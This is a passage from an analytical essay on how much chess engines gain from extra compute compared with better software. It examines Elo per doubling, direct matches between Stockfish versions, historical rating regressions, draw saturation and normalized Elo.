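Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tried a different method in 1997. They had Hyatt's program Crafty analyse 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often one more ply changed its choice of move. The rate hardly fell, staying at about 15% to 17% from 9 to 14 plies. Heinz found the same with his own program, DarkThought, down to 16 plies. These findings need not contradict the Fritz results, because the method doesn't measure how many extra games the new moves win, and a new move can be only slightly better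 than the old one, or no better at all. Replying to the Houdini results in Laskos's thread, Hyatt said that returns had always diminished in such tests without reaching zero at any practical speed.

### Where the figure of 70 Elo per doubling comes from

Chess forums have repeated the figure of 70 points for years, and it doesn't seem to have a single origin. Hippke, who had quoted it earlier, later called it "forum wisdom that is perhaps not the last word". The figure is reasonable for strong engines of the 2010s in fast games on one core. Laskos's fitted curve gives about 70 points for Houdini 3 at the CCRL time limit of 40 moves in 4 minutes on one processor core, which is about 8 million nodes per move. The gain falls to about 55 with 40 minutes and about 45 with 120 minutes. Stockfish 8 averaged 70 between 256,000 and 2 million nodes per move, and Stockfish 9 gained 83 points at one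 minute for 40 moves and 66 at two minutes.

Two older estimates are close to the rule of 70 Elo points per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* reports that the team that built Deep Blue expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. The paper's own estimate is 73, but it includes gains from better software as well as faster computers, so its agreement with the rule is partly a coincidence.

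Forum members also expected the Elo gain from doubling to shrink as computers got faster. In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai put the gain at around 70 points and predicted it would fall to 50 by 2017. The Stockfish 9 results fit that prediction for long games but not for short ones. More recently, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass wrote that today's top engines gain almost nothing from a doubling, though he gave no measurements.

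The best recent measurements come from John Kominek, who posted them in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* in November 2025. He ran node-doubling matches with five versions of Stockfish, up to version 16, at a fixed number of nodes per move. For each version he reported the largest gain from any single doubling:

| Stockfish version | Largest gain from one doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.31 | 100 |
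| 2.11 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 11 | 229 |
| 16 | 319 |

For version 16, the peak of 319 occurs at very low node counts, and the curve flattens as it approaches a limit that Kominek puts near 4000 on his scale. These figures don't show how much a doubling helps a current engine at normal speed. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second, or 15 billion in 30 seconds, which is almost ten doublings beyond the top of Hippke's ladder. The small-speedup tests behind *Estimating Idea Production* imply 99 points per doubling, which is hard to reconcile with Blass's "almost 0". The choice of openings may explain part of the disagreement, since engines draw less often when a game begins from an unbalanced position.

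Laskos came to a similar view in 2020, when he withdrew his general statements about Elo per doubling in *Doubling of time control* because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

### Whether the flattening belongs to chess or to the engines

A reader of Hippke's post asked whether diminishing returns are built into chess or arise because programmers tune their engines to play well with fewer nodes. Hippke replied that developers test most changes in very fast games, at a few million nodes per move, while the leading competitions allow up to 90 minutes, so programmers have reason to care about high node counts. He thought nobody optimizes for much lower counts, though he suggested asking a Stockfish developer. If he was right, this lack of tuning could explain some of the steep drop at the bottom of the ladder, but it's a poor explanation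 for the flat part at the top.

Kominek's explanation is that chess is a fairly short, finite game. Once two engines make only about one mistake in 1,000 moves, they draw most of their games and have little room to improve their results. On this view, better software lets an engine approach roughly the same limit sooner, which fits the steeper peaks of later versions. Kominek noted in the same thread that the Stockfish team develops on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster and that the improvements carry over to small machines.

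Cscuile's Leela network, however, stopped improving at 400,000 nodes per move, and another user replied that Leela still played badly in competition with over 800,000. A plateau at that level can't be due to perfect play, so it must come from the network or the search. Engines also differ in how they respond to extra time. According to rebel13.nl, Alfil 15.4 was rated 122 points higher on a list that allows 20 minutes for 40 moves than on one that allows 4 minutes, while Shredder 13 was rated 31 points lower. Chess itself probably sets the eventual limit on Elo, while the engine determines how soon extra computing power starts to help less. The limit also depends partly on the test. Kominek thought that unbalanced openings might raise it from about 4000 to 4500.

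### The shape of the curve

Under the power law from the previous section, Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite such fits for training compute in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four. In the 2025 thread, chess-engine developer Larry Kaufman suggested a similar rule for search, that doubling the speed should give a score ratio close to 2 to 1, or 120 Elo points. Kominek replied that no single factor converts Elo into thinking time. The Houdini data support this, since the gain per doubling fell from 303 points to 68.

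The curve can still look straight over a short range. Kominek describes the full curve as a distorted S, with small gains at very low compute, large gains in the middle and small gains again at the top. He thinks the early depth experiments all fell within the nearly straight middle part. One commenter on Hippke's post suspected that chess programmers had made the opposite mistake, taking an ordinary logarithmic curve for one that was levelling off.

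Another proposed shape makes Elo proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that the gain per doubling shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes per move. This is too gentle for Houdini. The first doubling should be worth about twice as much as the thirteenth, and it was worth 4.5 times as much. Laskos's rule of thumb squares the logarithm:

$$\text{Elo gain from doubling} \approx \frac{18{,}100}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

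It gives 313 points at 2,000 nodes and 71 at 8.2 million, close to the measured 303 and 68. It doesn't work for Stockfish 8, for which it predicts 71 points in the top match instead of 14.

We can adjust the log-of-log curve to fit Houdini's first and last gains by measuring compute in units of 250 nodes instead of single nodes, although it then falls about 45 points short on the second, third and fourth doublings. The next table extends this curve, Laskos's fitted curve and a straight line beyond the last Houdini measurement, at 16 million nodes per move, and shows the compute multiplier for two gains in rating:

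| Assumed shape | Multiplier for 100 points | Multiplier for 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line at 68 points per doubling | 2.8 | 160 |
| Log of log, adjusted | 3.0 | 840 |
| Laskos's fitted curve | 3.0 | 2,400 |

The curve's shape hardly affects the multiplier for a gain of 100 points, but it changes the multiplier for a gain of 500 points by a factor of 15. One participant in the 2016 thread fitted the Komodo series with a curve that levels off less than 100 points above the last measurement. If that curve is right, no amount of extra compute would produce even the 100-point gain.

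## Old chess engines against new ones: direct matches and historical ratings

The handicap experiments changed an engine's compute but kept its software the same. To find the multiplier for better software, we need to compare two different engines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposes two matches, one on old hardware with the new engine slowed down and one on modern hardware with extra compute for the old engine.

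Christiano wanted to separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Only the match on modern hardware includes the effect of adaptation, so dividing its multiplier by the one from old hardware isolates that effect. In Christiano's made-up example, the multipliers are 10,000 on modern hardware and 100 on old hardware, so adaptation accounts for a factor of 100. The match on old hardware may understate what programmers could have achieved, because few of them still work on engines for slow machines.

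This kind of adaptation changes the slope, the number of Elo points an engine gains per doubling of compute. Suppose that modern hardware is 1,000 times as fast as the old hardware, and that the new engine matches the old one with a hundredth of the old hardware's compute. The new engine then needs 100,000 times as much compute to rise from the old engine's rating to its own rating on modern hardware. If the old engine needs 10 million times as much for the same rise, it needs seven tenfold increases where the new engine needs five, so the new engine gains on average 1.4 times as many Elo points per doubling. Kominek's measurements, in which later versions of Stockfish had higher peak gains, are consistent with this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains in language models also depend on scale.

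Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine and the Stockfish that won a leading engine tournament as the new one. He wanted a third engine to check the direct results. He also wanted to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics if producing them took more computing than people could have afforded at the time. Otherwise, gains that came from large computers would appear in the multiplier as improvements in programming.

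Most of these details probably matter by less than a factor of two in compute. In Hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the largest endgame tables add about 50 Elo points, which is a factor of 1.6 in compute at 70 points per doubling. Thinking during the opponent's turn is like having 30% more time. Extra memory seems to add only a few points for Stockfish.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

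Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8 in his 2020 and 2021 ladders, which cover part of the match on old hardware. For the match on modern hardware, he used Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. His results don't give both multipliers for any single pair of engines, so we can't calculate the adaptation factor from them.

Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, an improvement of 1.54 times a year over eight years. Hippke gives a range of 30 to 35, which is surprisingly narrow. At 70 Elo points per doubling of compute, it implies an error of less than 10 points in either direction. A match of 100 games, the minimum he recommends, has a standard error of about 15 points even if four-fifths of the games are draws. He may have combined several matches at different time limits.

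All the games were fast, with 30 seconds or less per game. Hippke strongly expected the result to hold for longer games, but longer games affect the multiplier in two opposite ways. The old engine gains less from each doubling when it already has plenty of time, which raises the multiplier. The rating gap between the engines also narrows, as it did between Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 18 on the Computer Chess Index, which lowers the multiplier. If the gap and the gain per doubling both fell by half, the multiplier would still be 32. We can't tell from blitz games which effect is larger.

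The figure of 32 also counts only search compute. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network (NNUE), and training that network took compute that Stockfish 3 didn't need. A chart in *Estimating Idea Production* shows a jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020 because of this change. Christiano had intended to use a version from before the change, which would have avoided the problem.

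Hippke then estimated how much of the progress came from hardware. A good home processor running Stockfish examined about 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly eight times as many. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute narrowed its gap to Stockfish 13 by 189 Elo points. That is 50% of the total gap on the CCRL rating list (379 points) and 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests (631 points), so Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress and better algorithms explain the rest.

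This calculation seems to use the wrong total. CCRL adjusts its time limits so that engines play on equivalent hardware, and the Stockfish team also compares versions on equal terms, so both gaps measure software alone. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer is the software gap plus the hardware gain, which comes to 568 or 820 Elo points, depending on which gap is used. Hardware accounts for 33% or 23% of that total. If we count doublings of compute instead of Elo points, hardware provided three and software five, so hardware's share is 38%.

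An earlier estimate by Hippke, in the comments under Christiano's post, has a different problem. He attributed 700 points over about eight years to software and 375 to a 400-fold increase in compute, which gave software about 70% of the total. But he assumed 70 points per doubling of compute, and a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would be worth about 600 points. Either the gain from compute should have been larger or the increase in compute should have been about 40-fold.

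### Six multipliers for one improvement

The two versions of Stockfish are a good test of the conversion formula $2^{D/s}$ because the direct match has already provided an answer. The next table applies the slopes from the previous sections to the two rating gaps:

| Method | Elo per doubling | Multiplier | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct match | not needed | 32 | 1.5 times |
| Self-test gap of 631, slope from Stockfish's faster games | 146 | 20 | 1.5 times |
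| CCRL gap of 379, usual slope | 70 | 43 | 1.6 times |
| Self-test gap of 631, slope from Stockfish's slower games | 99 | 83 | 1.7 times |
| Self-test gap of 631, usual slope | 70 | 520 | 2.2 times |
| CCRL gap of 379, top of the Stockfish 8 ladder | 24 | about 50,000 | 3.9 times |

The multipliers for the same two programs range from 20 to 50,000. Taking the eighth root to get yearly rates compresses that range to between 1.5 and 3.9.

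The best conversions use a rating gap and a slope measured under similar conditions. The Stockfish project's slopes convert its self-test gap into multipliers of 20 and 83, on either side of the 32 from the match. The usual 70 points per doubling works well with the CCRL gap, but with the self-test gap it overestimates the multiplier by a factor of 16. Getting exactly 32 would require a slope of 76 for the CCRL gap and 126 for the self-test gap. The bottom row is not a serious estimate, because it combines a gap between two engines with a slope from a third engine, measured in games with far more thinking time.

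The 83-fold improvement also helps to interpret the 55% annual growth in *Estimating Idea Production*. Over eight years, an 83-fold improvement is a growth rate of 55% a year if growth compounds continuously, which is how the paper calculates other growth rates. If its 55% for Stockfish is also a continuously compounded rate, efficiency was multiplied by 1.73 a year rather than 1.55, and the closeness of 1.55 to the direct match's 1.54 would be a coincidence.

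Hippke's numbers don't fit together perfectly. Three doublings of compute closed 189 points of the gap, an average of 63 points each, and five doublings closed all of it. If the whole gap was 379 points, the last two doublings added an average of 95 points each, so returns increased instead of diminishing. If the gap was 631 points, they added an average of 221 each. If the last two doublings had added no more than 63 points each, the whole gap would have been at most 315 points.

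The likely explanation is that the 189 comes from Hippke's matches and the 379 from a different pool of opponents. Chance could also explain it. If each doubling was worth 76 points, three of them should have closed 227, which is 38 more than 189, and a 100-game match between engines this far apart can easily be off by 40 points. Either way, dividing 189 by 379 doesn't reliably show how much of the gap the extra hardware closed.

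### Why the opponents matter

The self-test gap is 1.66 times as large as the CCRL gap. The Stockfish team plays new versions against old ones, while CCRL tests each engine against many others. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, gives a plausible reason why playing against a similar engine exaggerates an advantage. When two copies of an engine play each other, the one that searches deeper finds everything its opponent finds and a little more. A different engine analyzes the position differently and will sometimes find something the deeper searcher missed.

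Nerici tried to explain why doubling an engine's speed seemed to add more Elo in self-play than on the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). He expected the gain to be smallest against human players, because engines resemble one another more than they do people. This fits Laskos's later view that the Elo gained per doubling depends on the opponents.

Laskos's *Elo points gain from doubling time* provides some evidence for the size of this effect. It matched Komodo 5 against Houdini 3, which always had one second per move. Komodo gained 107 points when its time rose from half a second to one second, then 93 and 81 for the next two doublings. At roughly similar thinking times, the 2016 Komodo series from the previous section gained 133, 112 and 101 points, about a fifth to a quarter more. The versions and computers were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.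 But if self-play raises the slope by a quarter while self-tests raise the gap between versions by two-thirds, using self-play for both numbers removes only part of the exaggeration.

A direct match avoids the slope problem, but the result still depends on which two engines play. Stockfish 3 with 32 times the compute scores half the points against Stockfish 13. The two might score differently against other engines, which is why Christiano asked for a third engine as a reference.

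### When one side wins every game

Hippke had first hoped to test Fritz from 1997, which Christiano also favoured, but it can't communicate with modern testing software. He instead chose Rebel 6.0, whose author had adapted a version to work with that software. An earlier version of Rebel had won the 1992 world computer chess championship. Hippke ran Rebel against Stockfish overnight on the same modern hardware, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

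A score of zero has no finite Elo equivalent, but we can calculate a lower bound. If Rebel had a 0.3% chance of a draw in each game and no chance of a win, it would lose 1,000 games in a row about 5% of the time. Its expected score would be 0.15%, which corresponds to a gap of 1,130 Elo points. The true gap is therefore probably at least that large. We can't calculate an upper bound from this result, since a gap of 2,000 or 5,000 points would almost certainly produce the same score.

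The published ratings of Stockfish 13 and of Rebel 6.0 on a 1990s Pentium also differ by 1,129 points, by coincidence. Rebel should have been much closer to Stockfish on a modern computer. Perhaps Rebel gains little from extra speed, or the ratings of programs so far apart aren't on the same scale. The software that connected Rebel to the testing program also used up some of Rebel's thinking time.

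Hippke calculated that a gap of 1,129 points would produce one draw in 2,199 games, so collecting ten draws would take about 15 days on a single processor core. The Elo formula gives one draw in about 330 games, which would reduce the time to a little over two days. Even at that rate, it is more efficient to give the weaker engine more compute until it starts scoring points, as Hippke did with Stockfish 3, than to measure a huge gap directly.

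Two other matches give lower bounds on the compute multiplier itself, because the old engine lost despite having far more computing power. *The future of computer chess*, the 2025 forum thread with Kominek's measurements, discusses a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish from before it had a neural network. Both ran on one core of a 2020 computer. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily. Stockfish's multiplier over Fruit was therefore more than 1,000, or at least 1.6 times a year for 15 years.

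*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a 2014 match meant to settle whether chess engines had improved over the previous decade or had only benefited from faster computers. Komodo, running on a smartphone, beat a top engine from 2006 running on a desktop computer that was 50 times as fast. This suggests a compute multiplier above 50 over eight years, which is again at least 1.6 times a year.

These bounds are slightly higher than Hippke's rate of 1.54 but don't contradict it. An engine with 1,000 times its usual time is far along the flatter part of its curve, where a modest rating gap can correspond to a very large multiplier. If the experimenters had slowed Stockfish down to Fruit's original level instead, the result could have been much smaller.

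### One program or the whole field

In a 2010 test described in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, Robert Hyatt compared the then-current version of his engine Crafty with the 1995 version. On the same hardware, the newer version was 360 Elo points stronger. At 60 points per doubling of compute, this is a multiplier of 64 over 15 years, or 1.3 per year. Comparing two versions of the same program is convenient, but the program may have improved faster or more slowly than the best engines.

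In the forum thread where Hyatt posted his *Final results*, the user rbarreira objected that the original question was about chess engines in general. Crafty's improvement is a good estimate for the field only if Crafty was about as close to the best engine in 1995 as in 2010. Forum members put the best engine of 2010 about 300 points above Crafty. If Crafty was equal to the best engine in 1995, the field gained 660 points, which raises the multiplier from 64 to about 2,000 and the yearly rate from 1.3 to 1.7.

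The choice of engines also changes how software compares with hardware. A thousandfold increase in speed is ten doublings, worth 600 Elo points at the same slope. Hardware therefore contributed more than software for Crafty, but slightly less for the field as a whole. The choice matters similarly in Hippke's experiment. Stockfish was already strong in 2013 and was among the best engines in 2021, so it should represent the field better than Crafty does, although Houdini was the top-rated program in 2013.

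### What the historical regressions measure

Direct matches cover only a few pairs of engines. The slope of 73 Elo per doubling in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* comes from a much longer record. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso compared the ratings of chess programs since 1957 with the number of positions each examined per second. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from the world computer championship. For Go, they used games between programs and people, and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second from 1990 onwards.

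| Game | Programs | Elo per tenfold increase | Elo per doubling | Variation explained | Typical error in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 | 73 | 88% | 180 |
| Go | 104 | 246 | 74 | 49% | 396 |

The "variation explained" is the share of the differences in Elo that a straight line through the data accounts for. Thompson and colleagues treat this as computing power's share of progress, which leaves 12% for everything else in chess. But they conclude that the share also implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness" the extra power. In Christiano's terms, the share combines bigger computers with software adapted to them.

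The estimate of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power probably also includes software improvements that would have helped on any computer. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points, leaving less than 4 points a year for better software. But Crafty gained 24 points a year from 1995 to 2010 on unchanged hardware. The regression attributes nearly all of the improvement to computers because computing power is its only explanatory variable.

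Go programs, for example, improved sharply after programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. The method chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. Two years later, the developers of MoGo, which used the method, ran the program on a supercomputer. A regression can't separate the rating points gained from the method from those gained from the machine, especially if nobody would have run the older programs on a supercomputer.

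*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that David Levy and Monty Newborn made a similar inference in 1991. They estimated that searching one level deeper took six times the speed and added 200 Elo points. As support, they noted that the best programs had gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing over those eleven years, which seems implausible.

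Two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, so in an appendix Thompson and colleagues compared changes in Elo with changes in computing power, which removes the common trend. The coefficient for Go fell slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. For chess it fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained just 3% of the variation. They describe the relationship as significant in every area, but the chess result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The chess analysis also uses 82 observations, against 31 programs in the main regression, so the two datasets must differ.

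Computing power may still be important in chess, since changes from one program to the next are noisy and programmers may take years to make full use of a faster machine. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on engineers' experiments and on programmers' willingness to pay for expensive hardware. The handicap matches support this claim, since reducing an engine's compute plainly makes it weaker. But evidence that compute helps doesn't establish that compute alone causes the gain of 242 points per tenfold increase.

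For Go, the regression slope is lower than the handicap results, even though the regression includes gains from better software. Grace reproduces tests in which a sixfold speedup was worth about 260 points in the middle of the range, or 100 per doubling, with smaller gains higher up. The regression gives only 74 per doubling. One possible reason is that the tests used other programs as opponents, while the historical ratings come from games against people, where Nerici expected smaller gains. The historical data also cover a far wider range of compute, including the flatter part of the curve.

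The large typical errors are another reason not to calculate multipliers for individual programs from these lines. A chess program 180 points above the line has the rating the line predicts for 5.6 times its compute. For Go, a typical error corresponds to a factor of about 40. Counting positions per second also leaves out the work done on each position, so a program with a slower but more accurate evaluation seems to use less compute than it does.

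### Rating lists and changing hardware

SSDF has tested chess programs against each other since 1984 and publishes their ratings. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program at the end of each year rises almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. Grace puts the increase at about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007.

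SSDF periodically moved to faster computers, so its ratings combine hardware and software gains. To separate them, we need to know how many points the faster hardware added. Chess programmers disagreed about this in the 2003 discussion that Nerici joined. The proposed figure in the discussion's title was 35 points per doubling, based on SSDF's figures, compared with estimates of 50 and 80 from elsewhere.

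The choice of slope makes an enormous difference over two decades. As a rough illustration, we can take the SSDF gain of 50 points a year and assume that hardware improved by 38% a year, the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found for chess. That is 0.46 doublings of compute a year. Dividing 50 points by the slope gives the total number of doublings a year, and subtracting 0.46 leaves the part due to software:

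| Elo per doubling | Total doublings per year | Doublings from software | Software multiplier, 1985 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 3,500 |
| 35 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 2.4 million |

Hardware explains most of the progress at 80 points per doubling, but at 35, software contributed twice as many doublings as hardware. All three rows use the same ratings and assumed hardware growth, so the slope, which chess programmers disagree about, alone changes the estimated software multiplier by a factor of about 200,000. The slope also probably changed over the 22 years.

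The 2008 jump shows how hard it is to separate hardware gains from software gains using the list alone. SSDF replaced a single-core 1,200 MHz processor with a quad-core 2,400 MHz one and moved from 32-bit to 64-bit software. At the same time, a new version of the leading engine, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Anyone looking only at the top rating could attribute the jump to either change.

Grace used other evidence to separate the effect of the new computers from that of Rybka. Ratings on CCRL and another list, CEGT, also jumped at around that time without any change in hardware, so much of the improvement must have come from Rybka. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of the new computers. If we count twice the clock speed and four times the cores as three doublings, that is 40 points per doubling, close to the 35 in the title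 of the 2003 discussion.

This estimate ignores that a second core usually helps less than doubling the speed of one core. Grace tried to remove the effects of the extra cores and the 64-bit software, and was left with 0 to 30 points for the doubling in clock speed. She considered her figures close to forum estimates of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. But 0 to 30 is well below 60, and some programs on the list may not have been able to use four cores.

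CCRL's standardized hardware makes its ratings more useful for measuring software. Rybka 1.1 was the best engine of 2006. By 2013, a version of Komodo had the highest rating among engines using the same number of processors, 256 points above Rybka 1.1. At 60 points per doubling, that gap is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 19, or about 1.5 per year, in line with Hippke's result for the following eight years. But nearly all of the gain came in the 2008 jump, so a period that ended before it or began after it would have given a yearly multiplier close to 1.

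Even on standardized lists, ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the engines. CCRL's organizers attributed some later jumps to experiments with their rating method. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list lost about 200 points, although people could still run the previous year's programs. At 60 points per doubling of compute, a multiplier calculated from ratings before and after that date would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

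## Draws, perfect play and the top of the rating scale

Even on a rating list with fixed hardware and methods, the Elo differences between the best engines shrink as the engines improve, because they draw more of their games. When nearly every game is a draw, which is called draw saturation, the differences almost disappear.

Suppose a new engine wins 9% of its games against an old one, draws 90% and loses 1%. Its score is 54%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 28 points. If we leave out the draws, it wins nine games for each one it loses, which converts into a lead of 382 points. At the usual 70 Elo per doubling of compute, 28 points give a compute multiplier of 1.3 and 382 points give 44.

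Real engines show a similar discrepancy. According to the Stockfish team, version 18 is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours. At 70 points per doubling, 46 points convert to a multiplier of 1.6. A ratio of 4 to 1 corresponds to 241 points in the Elo formula, which would convert to a multiplier of 11.

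### Whether draws change the multiplier

Neither 1.3 nor 44 is reliable, because both use a slope measured in other matches. Draws also reduce the number of points that an engine gains from extra compute. If the slope would be 70 points per doubling of compute without draws, and draws shrink it in the same proportion as the gap, the slope falls to about 5. A lead of 28 points then equals 5.5 doublings, which again gives a multiplier of 44. The conversion can therefore still work when draws are frequent, as long as the gap and the slope come from games with the same openings, time limits and opponents.

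Test results collected in the Stockfish project's *Useful data* provide a check. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from balanced openings and from unbalanced ones, which give one side a clear advantage. The testers then gave Stockfish 14 four, six and eight times as much thinking time. Each match had about 72,000 games.

| Time per game | Openings | Lead of version 17 at equal time | Lead when version 14 has 8 times as long | Multiplier from matching | Multiplier at 70 Elo per doubling |
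|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s per move | Unbalanced | 165 | −18 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 s + 0.1 s per move | Balanced | 108 | −15 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s per move | Unbalanced | 164 | 46 | about 17 | 5.1 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s per move | Balanced | 72 | 7 | about 12 | 2.0 |

In the longer games, balanced openings cut the lead from 164 points to 72, and applying the borrowed slope to the 72-point lead gives a multiplier of only 2. Matching the two engines by giving Stockfish 14 more time gives a far larger multiplier with either set of openings. But Stockfish 14 never caught up in the longer games, so the last two matching figures assume that each further doubling of its time would help as much as the doubling from four to eight times. The Stockfish team's rounded figures are 6 for the shorter games and 16 for the longer ones.

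The team points out that the time needed for equality doesn't depend on how one defines Elo, but depends somewhat on the openings. The difference between 6.5 and 5.3 is much too large to be sampling error in matches of this size, so Stockfish 17's advantage is probably greater in some kinds of position than in others.

The results also show that draws don't shrink every Elo difference by the same proportion. In the longer games from balanced openings, the first two doublings of Stockfish 14's time closed 26 points each, but the third closed only 12. Extra time brought Stockfish 14 closer to its opponent's strength and made draws more common. One engine came out ahead in 38% of the game pairs at equal time, but in only 8% when Stockfish 14 had eight times as long. Converting the 72-point lead using the average slope from the first two doublings would give a multiplier of about 7, which is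 too low.

Frequent draws also reduce precision, but by less than the small Elo differences alone would, because results vary less from game to game. At eight times the thinking time, the standard error was about 0.3 points from balanced openings and 0.6 from unbalanced ones. The last doubling added 12 points from balanced openings and 42 from unbalanced ones. The error in the multiplier depends on the rating error divided by the slope, so the balanced match needed about twice as many games for the same precision.

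The number of games needed rises steeply as play approaches perfection. To see ten wins or losses, a tester needs 100 games if 90% are draws and 10,000 if 99.9% are. If both engines play perfectly and the opening is a theoretical draw, every game is a draw. Giving the old engine more compute then doesn't change the results, so no number of games can determine the multiplier. Small board games already have this kind of plateau, as Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four.

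### How often the best engines draw

The Stockfish FAQ puts the draw rate between top engines of similar strength near 100% when games begin from the normal starting position or a balanced opening, especially with long time limits and powerful hardware. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski played Stockfish 17.1 against a development version without an opening book. 98% of the games were draws with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and all of them were draws with twice as much time.

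Uski's matches had only 100 games each, so they can't show that doubling the time made a difference. Even after 100 draws in a row, the true rate of decisive games could be as high as 3%. The title's "practically perfect" also overstates the evidence, because two versions of the same engine can share a weakness that neither exploits.

Draw rates were much lower a decade ago. In *Stockfish Dev vs Stockfish 8 (1 Year anniversary)*, gogamoga reported 77% draws in 1,000 games between Stockfish versions from 2016 and 2017, played at three minutes per game plus one second per move. The newer version won 166 games and lost 66, a lead of 35 Elo points if draws are counted and 160 if they are excluded.

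Older rating-list figures in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* suggest that draws increase with thinking time. On CCRL, 31% of games were draws at 4 minutes for 40 moves and 37% at 40 minutes. On CEGT, the rate was 45% at 120 minutes. The two lists tested different engines, and such lists include many games between unequal opponents, so these rates are weak evidence about the best engines.

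A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* made a rough estimate from the rating list of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). At three minutes per move on a modern eight-core processor, an engine would have to be rated more than 200 points below the top to sometimes lose to Stockfish from a balanced position. The contributor also wrote that Stockfish's progress tests stopped using balanced openings in June 2023 because decisive games had become too rare to justify the computing time.

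### Unbalanced openings

The usual remedy is to start games from a position in which one side is close to winning. The result then depends on whether that side can convert its advantage, and a small mistake by either engine is more likely to change the outcome. Stockfish now scales its evaluations so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. Near that point, a win and a draw are about equally likely.

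Unbalanced openings keep the draw rate near one half. In a Stockfish test from August 2025, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025), 48% of the short games and 49% of the long games were draws, so thinking time hardly affected the rate.

Some decisive games don't help to compare the engines, though. We calculate from the published totals that both games were draws in about 28% of the pairs of long games. In another 30%, each engine won once, so the pair ended level. One engine came out ahead in the remaining 42%.

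If the advantage is too large, the favoured side wins both games of nearly every pair, and the engines again become hard to tell apart. A user in the GitHub discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* complained that Stockfish's opening book had this problem. Someone from the project replied that the team was monitoring the positions and might filter some out, but saw no urgent need to change the book.

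Unbalanced openings enlarge both the rating gap and the slope, so converting a gap measured with them into a compute multiplier requires a slope measured with them too. Stefan Pohl runs a rating list that uses such openings, with three minutes per game plus a second per move. When he gave 30% more time to the engine Torch 3, he measured a gain of 20 points, or about 53 per doubling. A 100-point gap on his list would therefore convert to a multiplier of about 3.7 at that level of play. Pohl tested whether unbalanced openings distort results and found that they don't, although the difference between 6.5 and 5.3 in the Stockfish matches suggests that they can change a multiplier a little.

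The choice of openings matters much less in fast games. In the Stockfish team's games at five seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move, version 15 was 628 points above version 7 with unbalanced openings, and 661 and 555 points above it with two other opening books. A 20% difference in thinking time changed version 15's rating by about 25 points with each book.

### Normalized Elo

Stockfish's volunteer testing system, Fishtest, also uses a different scale. Normalized Elo divides an engine's average lead by the amount its results vary:

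$$\text{nElo} = \frac{800}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score per game and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single game's score. The constant, about 347, makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for nearly equal players who never draw, because $\sigma$ is then one half. Fishtest uses the results of game pairs, which removes the variation caused by openings that favour one side.

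In the example with 9% wins, 90% draws and 1% losses, $\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is 0.04 and $\sigma$ is about 0.153 if we treat the games as independent. The normalized Elo lead is therefore 91 points, compared with an ordinary Elo lead of 28 points. Normalized Elo reduces the effect of draws but doesn't remove it. If draws rose to 99% while wins still outnumbered losses by 9 to 1, the ordinary lead would fall to 3 points and the normalized lead to 28.

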